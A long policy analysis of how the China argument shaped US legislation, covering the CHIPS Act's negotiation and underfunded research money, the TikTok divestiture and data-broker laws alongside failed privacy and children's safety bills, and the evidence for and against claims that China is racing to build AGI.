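Republican support in the House rose from one vote to 24 in six months, while the $52 billion for chips and the argument about China stayed the same. Support grew because negotiators had removed the parts Republicans disliked most, but 187 of 211 House Republicans still voted no. The bill faced a harder test in the Senate, where it needed at least 13 Republican votes to reach 60 because Sanders was opposed and two Democrats were absent.

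### Most of the China provisions fell out

The final law included a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. Neither the Senate nor the House bill had contained the credit, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Passes Chips-Plus Package, House Passage Imminent* (2022). Supporters and critics both put the cost of the chip provisions, including the credit, at about $76 billion. The law also authorized roughly $200 billion for research.

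The act kept few of the measures aimed directly at China. The main one bars companies that take the subsidies from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. *Congress, China and the Plan to Compete* (Chen, 2022) lists what negotiators dropped, including government review of American investment in China, a ban on federal purchases of Chinese drones, closer ties with Taiwan and a path to immigration for people from Hong Kong. A proposal to let more foreign science graduates stay in the United States, which some senior Republicans had at first supported, failed because the right of the party opposed it. An amendment to tighten the screening of researchers was dropped after advocacy groups warned that it could worsen discrimination against Asian Americans.

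The trade provisions were the bill's largest loss. The Hill's *Chips bill nears finish line without aggressive China trade restrictions* reported that the White House and congressional leaders gave up on them after chipmakers threatened to abandon planned factories unless the subsidies passed before the August recess. House Democrats had wanted trade rules that labor unions favored, while Senate Republicans wanted broad exemptions from tariffs. Business groups had fought the investment review, which by one estimate would have covered 43 percent of American direct investment in China over the previous two decades. Once the trade provisions and the investment review were gone, both business and labor could support the bill. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, compared competing with China to a marathon, which one side can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner.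 Congress kept the measures meant to speed up the United States and dropped most of those meant to slow China.

Leaders also cut provisions that the two chambers largely agreed on, to get a smaller package passed. *House of Dragonslayers* (Zhang, Jin and Caruana, 2022) compares provisions that were in both chambers' bills but not in the final law. Several were nearly identical in the two bills, including money for military training in Asia and experts to help companies rely less on Chinese suppliers. Congress later passed some of the dropped ideas in other laws, including a ban on federal purchases of Chinese drones in the defense act for fiscal year 2024 and the investment rules in December 2025.

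The losses also included Trade Adjustment Assistance, which funded retraining and income support for American workers who lost jobs to imports. Nearly 100,000 workers depended on the program. The House bill would have renewed it, but it expired the same month.

### Shortages, lobbying and factories

Zhang and his coauthors, whose institute favors engagement with Beijing, argue that the bills behind the law dealt with domestic problems that had no direct connection to China, and that the China label then made it harder to do everything American manufacturing needed. They are partly right, since the House science bills had domestic aims and companies were asking for help with a chip shortage. But Schumer and Young had China in mind from the beginning, and the broader measures failed mostly because Republicans opposed them, as they probably would have under any label.

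The chip shortage explains the timing better than the China threat does. Support for funding the new grant program grew quickly in early 2021, when the pandemic disrupted chip supplies and car plants began to close. In the 2022 debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), Young said General Motors had idled its plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, twice that year for lack of chips. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who managed the bill, said shortages had cost the economy $240 billion in the previous year.

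The shortage was a weak reason to build factories, though, because factories take years to open. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, made this point in the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to House Amendment to Senate Amendment* (2022). He expected the new supply to arrive after the industry had recovered on its own and cause a glut. Democrats answered by citing national security. Joseph Morelle of New York said China was spending $150 billion on its own chip industry and asked whether America wanted to depend on foreign competitors.

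Sanders blamed lobbying, saying that the industry had spent $19 million on it that year and that Intel, the largest American company that makes its own chips, had spent $100 million on lobbying and campaign contributions over two decades. Chip companies had also spent nearly $250 billion in ten years on buying back their own shares. He asked why Congress set aside its concern about the deficit for chipmakers when that concern had stopped it from extending a tax credit for parents or building affordable housing. Cantwell replied that she probably shared more of his priorities than he thought, but that chips were as essential to the country as wheat. Lobbying helps explain why the bill kept the subsidies but lost the investment review that the industry's allies opposed. It explains less about how members voted, because companies lobbied both parties and most Republicans still voted against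 the bill.

Factories explain more of the House vote. The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden’s desk* lists the 24 Republicans who voted yes, and eight of them came from Ohio, where Intel had announced a huge plant that January. Two-thirds of Ohio's 12 House Republicans supported the bill, compared with about 8 percent of Republicans from other states. John Katko of New York said the law could bring "transformational investments" to his district. But no Republican from Arizona voted yes, though Intel was expanding there too. Freedom from party pressure also mattered, since at least nine of the 24 had already announced their retirement or lost a primary.

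Members who defied their leaders to vote for the law named China. Tom Cole of Oklahoma, a state with no large chip project at stake, called the law a step toward "keeping Communist China at bay". Michael McCaul of Texas said he would vote for "what's right for the country and national security", though Texas also expected new factories. These statements are only moderate evidence of why the members voted as they did, because a member is more likely to mention security in public than a factory in his district.

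The order of events is better evidence that China mattered. Congress set up the subsidy program in a defense act, on security grounds, before the shortage became a political crisis. The security grounds gave Republican senators a reason to support chipmakers that they did not have for other industries, and the law would have failed without at least 13 of their votes. The shortage and the promised factories then made the bill urgent. But the security argument did not overcome a dispute over taxes and climate spending, which stopped the bill for most of July and lost it the support of most House Republicans.

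### The research money that did not follow

The law authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, including $20 billion for a new directorate to turn research into products. The $20 billion was what remained of the $100 billion Schumer and Young had first proposed for technology. Congress has since given NSF as a whole much less than the law authorized.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
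|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

Over the four years NSF received about $37 billion of an authorized $62 billion. Its budget fell while the targets rose, partly because a 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit capped most domestic spending. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget to about $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress refused, but it did not fund the agency at the law's targets either. It has not yet set the agency's budget for 2027, the last year the law covers.

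Members of both parties kept warning about Chinese science throughout this period. The China argument was enough to win the single vote needed for the chip money, which the law itself provided. It has not secured the research increases, which need new votes every year and compete with everything else in the budget.

### What became of the program after 2025

By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had committed most of the $39 billion set aside for factory grants. In March President Trump called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it, but Congress did not. In July Republicans passed a budget law, without Democratic votes, that raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. Many Republicans who had opposed the subsidies in 2022 thus voted to enlarge one of them. The increase was a small part of a huge bill, though,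 so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of it.

The administration also changed the terms for companies that had already won grants. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion of the company's grants, most of them under the CHIPS Act. Congress had passed the act to strengthen American chipmakers against China, but it also gave the president power over Intel, the largest of them, and his accusation about Tan's ties to China was part of how he used that power.

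*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes the negotiations using court documents that WIRED reported. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board minutes show that directors found the terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, is suing the board and the department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated better terms, including immediate payment. The court has set a hearing for December 10, 2026.

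Sanders had proposed something similar in 2022. His amendment would have required companies receiving grants to give the government shares, or rights to buy them, and to promise not to send jobs abroad or fight unions. Cantwell objected, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Sanders welcomed the administration's effort to take a stake in Intel. The government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts their value at about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November.

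## The TikTok law and the privacy law that did not pass

Apps, websites and data brokers (companies that buy and resell personal information) gather detailed records of where Americans go, what they buy and whom they talk to, and no general federal law limits what companies may do with those records. In spring 2024 Congress considered two bills meant to keep the records from China and other hostile states, and both became law within seven weeks. A bill that would have given Americans privacy rights against companies of any nationality died in committee that June. Another, to protect children online, passed the Senate in July but never got a vote in the House.

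### Two laws against foreign adversaries

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users in 2024, belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing-based company. President Trump had tried to ban it by executive order in 2020, but the courts blocked him. On March 5, 2024, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Select Committee on China, introduced the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The House passed it on March 13 by 352 votes to 65. Fifty Democrats and 15 Republicans voted no, many of them out of concern for free speech.

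The law forbids American companies to distribute, maintain or update an app that a foreign adversary controls. App stores and hosting companies must drop such an app or face fines of up to $5,000 per user, but users themselves are not punished. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law names TikTok and ByteDance, and the president can add other large apps. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* explains that an app can stay if its owner carries out a "qualified divestiture". The president must find that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out any continuing operational relationship with the old owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

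ByteDance had 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was in prospect. The law firm Pillsbury lists the other conditions, including evidence of significant progress and binding legal agreements to complete the sale.

The companion law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, forbids data brokers to sell, rent or pass Americans' sensitive data to the same four countries or to firms they control. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), counts a firm as controlled if it is headquartered in one of those countries, or if owners based there hold at least 20 percent of it or direct it. Sensitive data includes health and financial records, private messages, anything about a person under 17, and location data accurate to within 1,850 feet. The Federal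 Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces the law. The House passed it 414 to 0 on March 20, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The Senate never voted on either bill separately. House leaders put both into a $95 billion package of aid, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok than the first version had. That change won over Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The House passed the part containing the two data measures by 360 to 58 on April 20, and the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18 three days later. President Biden signed it on April 24. The separate House votes in March are a better sign of support for the two measures.

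### The general privacy bill

The members who managed the data-broker bill in the House said it was a partial answer. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, said the best response to data brokers was a comprehensive national privacy law, but that Congress should do what it could now. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's Republican chair, called the bill a complement to her work on such a law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said it "only underscores the need" for one.

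Rodgers and Cantwell published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act on April 7. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, and let people see, correct and delete what companies held about them. Companies would have needed a person's express consent to pass sensitive data to others. People could have sued companies that broke the rules. The act would also have overridden most state privacy laws.

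Those last two features had long divided the parties. Democrats generally wanted to allow lawsuits and keep strong state laws such as California's intact, while Republicans and business groups wanted a single national rule and few lawsuits. In 2022 the same House committee had approved a similar bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, largely because Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected to losing their state's protections. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, names state law and liability as the main reasons privacy bills failed despite support from both parties.

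In June 2024 Rodgers and Pallone tried to save the bill by removing parts of it. Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* reports that the new version dropped both a section on civil rights and automated decisions and a right to opt out of important decisions made by algorithms. Civil rights groups then turned against the bill, while Republicans still opposed the right to sue. Advertisers said the bill would "eviscerate" their industry, according to MediaPost's *House Committee Cancels Privacy Bill Markup*.

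The committee was due to vote on June 27. Axios (2024) reported that House Republican leaders held a call with committee members the night before. A few minutes before the session, a staff member announced that it was cancelled. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, found out along with the public, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Rodgers said this was "not how the House is supposed to operate". She retired at the end of the year, and the bill went no further.

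The two China laws replaced the general privacy bill in the sense that Congress passed them instead, although their own sponsors had called the general bill the better answer. They are much less likely to have caused its failure. The bill's opponents in June objected to its treatment of lawsuits and state law and to the loss of civil rights protections, and its predecessor had failed over some of the same questions two years before either China law existed. The sponsors may have given up some leverage, because a ban on selling data to China was the one piece of privacy law that every voting member of the House supported, and they might have used it to help pass less popular provisions. But the aid package moved through Congress in April, when the general bill was nowhere near ready.

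### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* noted that the June 27 session was also supposed to take up ten other bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced that bill in the Senate in 2022. The bill would give social media platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps when designing their products to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

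The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, together with a bill on children's data. The majority was larger than the one for the aid package containing the TikTok law, and supporters did not need to invoke China to win it. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders never brought it to the floor, saying they feared it would restrict free speech. Some liberal groups shared that fear because they expected officials to use the bill's duty of care against material for gay and transgender teenagers. Technology companies also lobbied hard against the bill.

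Congress could not pass the privacy bill as a security measure, but the bill had plenty of support anyway. It failed because House leaders controlled which bills came to a vote and disliked its central provision. Talk of China seems to have had little to do with the bill's failure.

### One person's location and three buyers

Suppose the company behind a woman's weather app records her location and sells the data to a broker. The broker's file shows where she sleeps, the office where she works and the clinic she visits once a month. The broker sells the file to a firm in Shanghai, an American insurance company and a former boyfriend who is stalking her.

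| Measure | Sale to the Shanghai firm | Sale to the insurer | Sale to the stalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law (enacted) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data-broker law (enacted) | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| American Privacy Rights Act (failed) | Banned without her consent | Banned without her consent | Banned without her consent |
| Kids Online Safety Act (not enacted) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

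The TikTok law is about who controls an app and the Kids Online Safety Act is about how platforms treat minors, so neither affects these sales. The data-broker law stops the sale to Shanghai, but it covers only companies selling data they did not collect directly from the person, so the weather app could sell her location straight to the Shanghai firm without breaking it. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts direct sales to Chinese buyers too, but for ordinary location data it applies only above 1,000 devices.

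The American Privacy Rights Act would have required her express consent for each of the three sales, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud. It would also have banned brokers from marketing data for stalking. The data-broker law is stricter in one respect, because a broker cannot get around it by obtaining her general consent.

Other laws give her some protection. Stalking is a crime, federal credit-reporting rules can restrict the data insurers use to decide whom to cover, and the FTC has used its general power over unfair practices to stop some brokers from selling sensitive location data. A few states go further, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. But no federal statute generally prohibits the broker from selling her location to an American.

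### What the public knew about TikTok, and what the Court used

Members based their votes on the TikTok bill partly on evidence the public has not seen. The Energy and Commerce Committee heard a classified briefing before it approved the bill 50 to 0, and senators had one later that month. Blumenthal and Blackburn afterward asked the government to declassify what they had heard. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who voted against the bill, said that nothing in the briefing she attended was unique to TikTok.

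The public case rested mostly on what China could do. *House Report 118-417*, the committee's explanation of the bill, said hostile countries could use such apps to collect vast amounts of data on Americans, spy on them and spread propaganda. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. One abuse was also well documented. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained American journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking company information.

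The public record contained strong evidence that China could use TikTok against Americans, but weaker evidence that it had already done so. An American intelligence official told the court that the government had no information that China had made TikTok manipulate what users in the United States saw, although ByteDance had censored material in other countries at China's demand.

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The government had argued that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and to secretly shape what they saw. The Court relied on the concern about data collection, finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. It therefore did not need to decide whether fear of propaganda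 could justify restricting a platform for speech.

The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices said they relied only on the public record, and Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was glad they had. The Court did not require proof that China had taken data through TikTok. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to do so because it had better ways to get information, but the Court replied that Congress and the president were entitled to make a reasonable prediction about a risk to national security.

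TikTok also argued that Congress could not be very worried about data if it left alone other apps that collected just as much. The Court answered that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". It added that TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified treating it differently.

### Is a foreign state's access a different harm?

The best defense of the two China laws is that they dealt with a separate harm that Congress had reason enough to address first. An insurer that misuses a customer's location data might raise her premium, and she can complain to a regulator or go to court. A foreign intelligence service might use the same data to blackmail an official or follow a soldier, and no American court can make it stop. The House report noted that the United States has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than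 a century, without waiting for a general law on what American broadcasters may do.

There was also public evidence for the data-broker law in particular. Pallone told the House that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, had found that commercially available data could rival the intelligence gathered by sophisticated surveillance. Researchers at Duke University had bought sensitive information about serving members of the military from brokers, some of it for as little as 12 cents a record.

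The defense justifies the order in which Congress acted better than it justifies stopping there. A general privacy law would also have reduced the danger from China, because data that companies never collect cannot be stolen or bought through an American front company. Chinese hackers have taken Americans' records in bulk from the federal personnel office and, according to a 2020 indictment, from the credit bureau Equifax. Neither of the 2024 laws requires American companies to hold less data or guard it better. Still, if the general bill could not have passed, rejecting the narrower laws would not have protected anyone.

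### A law the president did not enforce

TikTok was unavailable in the United States for about half a day on January 18 and 19, 2025. Trump, who by then opposed a ban, took office on January 20 and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension, but its conditions had not been met because there was no binding agreement to sell the app. He extended the pause with four more orders that year, and it lasted into January 2026. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their stores in February 2025, after the administration assured them they would not face penalties.

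Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* found that Republicans in Congress had let Trump flout the law repeatedly without taking legislative or legal action. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, had called the June deadline an "inflection point", but Congress let it pass like the others. In January 2025, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed extending the deadline by law, which would have kept TikTok running without ignoring the statute, but Congress did not take up the proposal.

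On September 25, 2025, Trump approved a plan for TikTok's American business and declared it a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on January 22, 2026. American and other non-Chinese investors, led by the software firm Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, now own most of the new company. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law would count the company as controlled by an adversary. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses a copy to the new company.

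The dispute is over that license. The administration says the new owners will retrain the algorithm on American data, with Oracle checking the code and storing the data. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told PBS before the details were final that "divestiture means severance, not supervision". In a letter to TikTok's American chief executive, the Office of Sen. Ed Markey (2026) called the delays illegal and said the license was the kind of continuing relationship Congress had tried to prohibit. Licensing a finished copy of the algorithm is arguably not cooperation in running it if the new company needs little help from ByteDance, but the administration has published few of the terms.

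Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the outcome looks much like Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Under that plan, ByteDance would have kept TikTok while Oracle stored Americans' data and inspected the code. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who succeeded Gallagher as chair of the House Select Committee on China, had rejected the plan, in an article the committee published, because it left ByteDance in control. The final deal changed TikTok's ownership, but it relies on much the same kind of monitoring.

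Moolenaar asked for a briefing in September 2025. When the deal closed, The Standard's *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* quoted him promising oversight and asking whether China would have influence over the algorithm. The law was supposed to settle such questions before any deal could go through. The House had voted more than five to one for a measure affecting an app used by half the country, which is good evidence of agreement on China. But most Republicans were unwilling to defend the law against a president of their own party. The law also lets the president judge whether a sale is good enough, so Congress would probably have needed a new law to overrule him.

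### Privacy law in late 2026

The United States still has no general privacy law. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September (*Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, 2026). The data-broker law remains in force, and the FTC has warned 13 brokers by letter to obey it.

The main general privacy bill is now the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans wrote without Democrats. Its sponsor, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, had spoken for the data-broker bill in 2024 as a protection against the Chinese Communist Party. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the new bill would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and companies would need consent to process sensitive data. It would not let people sue, and it would override related state laws, though 22 states have privacy laws and some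 are stronger. The bill could put some limit on all three sales of data about the woman with the weather app, but if she lived in Maryland, she would lose that state's flat ban.

China came up in that debate as a reason for caution about regulation. Brett Guthrie, who now chairs Energy and Commerce, told the June hearing that the United States was "competing with China to innovate" and not with Europe to regulate, but that it also had to protect people's data, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). In 2024 members had cited China as a reason to restrict the data trade, and two years later the committee's chair was citing it in favor of a lighter privacy law. This is some evidence that the China argument weakens domestic protections. However, Republicans opposed lawsuits and strict state laws long before talk of a race with China, and at the same hearing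 Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, pressed for companies to need permission before sharing anyone's data.

Congress has made more progress on children's safety. In June, Guthrie and Pallone agreed on the KIDS Act, which includes privacy rules for minors and a federal registry of data brokers. The House passed it 267 to 117. The bill calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms but leaves out the duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Blackburn, Blumenthal and Cantwell objected that this was too weak. Also in June, the White House offered to back the Kids Online Safety Act if Congress would block state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026).

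The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Before the fall recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of each chamber called the duty of care a red line.

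Supporters of a related bill are trying to pass it through the defense act, as lawmakers have done with many China measures. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the Senate's version for fiscal year 2027 includes a proposal by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The proposal has no connection to China, and it must survive the final negotiations before it can reach the president.

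## The claim that China is racing to artificial general intelligence

The claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is easier to check than the case against TikTok, which is partly classified. The commission that made the AGI claim famous published its evidence, and China publishes its main plans for AI. The claim matters for policy because, if it is true, the United States has a reason to hurry and to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

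### A Manhattan Project for AI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, one of the two bodies Congress set up in 2000 to watch China, released its annual report. MeriTalk reported that the report contained 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report, proposes that Congress give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposes that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government have its orders filled before those of a supplier's other customers.

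The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every area of thinking, and added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second goal is much harder than the first. The recommendation contained nothing about keeping such a system under control.

Four senators had taken a more cautious approach six months earlier. Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, who wrote the Endless Frontier Act, joined Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds in noting that people did not agree on what AGI was. They asked congressional committees to define it and to judge how likely and how dangerous it was before writing policy.

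### What the commission knew about China

The commission had plenty of evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. A 2017 government plan set 2030 as the deadline for doing so, two months after a Google program beat China's best Go player. China had put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into its chip industry since 2014, and it aimed to raise its total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. By June 2024 about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. The commission also listed military uses China was pursuing, such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making tools.

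None of this shows that China was racing to AGI. In the report, the commission mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States pursue it. Most of the comparisons also favored the United States, which led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. By one estimate, Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese companies trailed American ones in AI by at least two years. The commission also suggested that censorship might hold Chinese models back, since companies had to test them on tens of thousands of questions to make sure the answers were politically safe.

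Commissioners went further in interviews than in the report. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also advising the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir at the time, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but he cited no evidence in the article.

Axios questioned two other commissioners in early 2025. Michael Kuiken, a former aide to Schumer, said he had proposed the AGI project himself. He argued that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Asked whether people might lose control of such a system, he agreed there were risks and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Randall Schriver, a Pentagon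 official in Trump's first administration, said complacency worried him more than the lack of regulation.

### An earlier commission, with members from industry

Another commission had already argued that the United States must organize itself to beat China at AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI figures from Microsoft and Google.

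In its final report, published in March 2021, that commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists what it wanted:

- more federal money for AI research, which the commission hoped would reach $32 billion a year outside defense by 2026
- a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI
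- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies
- tighter export controls on the machines that make chips

Several members worked for companies that could expect to sell the government AI and cloud services under such a program. Their advice therefore deserves close examination, though Congress could hardly have found people who understood the technology without turning to those companies. The 2021 proposals also depended less on guessing China's aims. More research money and better military software would be useful whether or not China wanted AGI, whereas a crash program to build it first makes sense mainly if someone else is close behind.

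### What Chinese officials and companies aim for

China's official plans mention general AI now and then but do not treat it as the main goal.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership | Pay attention to developing general AI and to preventing its risks |
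| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative, the main national AI strategy | Spread AI through the economy, with no mention of AGI |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 | "Explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so officials who use it may mean something less ambitious. Transformer cites an article by China's main economic planning agency that compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Such technologies make a country richer as they spread, and using them widely matters more than inventing them first. Beijing has also not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

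Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in April 2026 to the commission that had called for the Manhattan Project. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said that American companies were racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China was trying to reach the most users with cheap, freely available models. He called it a mistake to assume that China shared the American fixation on the leading edge. China had not yet bought the AI chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it, apparently because it preferred to build up its own chip industry, even if that meant shortages. A government in a great hurry would probably have bought them.

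Lohn did see risks from China. He described smuggled chips, efforts to recruit or pressure researchers, and accusations by American companies that Chinese developers had trained models on their output. He also expected China to have stronger reasons to steal American models as those models became better at hacking.

The evidence about Chinese companies is more mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the AI industry, and Chinese authorities later advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Both measures suggest that Beijing sees AI as a strategic asset, but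 neither was specific to AGI.

Chinese companies have spent much less than their American rivals. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, while the largest American companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a single year. Chinese companies spend less partly because China cannot get enough advanced chips, so their spending is better evidence of what they can do than of what they want to do.

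Some Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

The best reading is that several Chinese companies want AGI, while the government is interested in it but is not racing to build it. Helberg's claim that "China" is racing does not clearly distinguish the companies from the government.

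### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that Americans invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the core of his argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but nearly all the people who describe this one are in the West, and many of them stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the AGI race that does exist is mainly among American companies.

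He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that there is no sign of a major Chinese Manhattan Project. They accept that the two countries are rivals in AI, but they object to the picture of a winner-takes-all contest, which they think discourages cooperation on safety and helps companies resist oversight, including by US states.

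There is good evidence that American companies promoted this claim. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited China in arguing for policies ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

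The claim also reached the top of the Biden administration. Senior officials told Axios in January 2025 that they had planned their moves on AI to keep China from getting ahead. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes that officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI came to worry mostly about China, and in particular about what it might do if it reached AGI first.

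Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of where the claim came from is persuasive, but the claim could still be true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. Some of the Americans who warn most loudly about China also seem to believe what they say. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for years that AI could be catastrophic and that democracies must build it first. Alibaba's talk of superintelligence also counts against the idea that only Americans frame AI this way.

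### Hidden intentions and visible capability

Kuiken's warning about surprise suggests a reply to all the evidence from Chinese plans, which is that a government racing to build a weapon might not announce it. China built its first atomic bomb through a secret national program and tested it in 1964. Intentions can also change within months, while it takes years to build up chips, data centers and skilled researchers. On this view, Congress should look at what China could do and prepare for the worst.

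This is a reasonable way to plan defenses, but it supports the commission less than it seems to. If capability is what counts, the commission's own chapter showed the United States ahead in nearly every part of AI it examined, apart from data, where each country had advantages. A secret program would also need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of power, which are harder to hide than a plan. The advice to assume that China will surprise us cannot be proved wrong, because a lack of evidence fits it as well as evidence does, so it can be a reason for caution but not a finding that China is racing.

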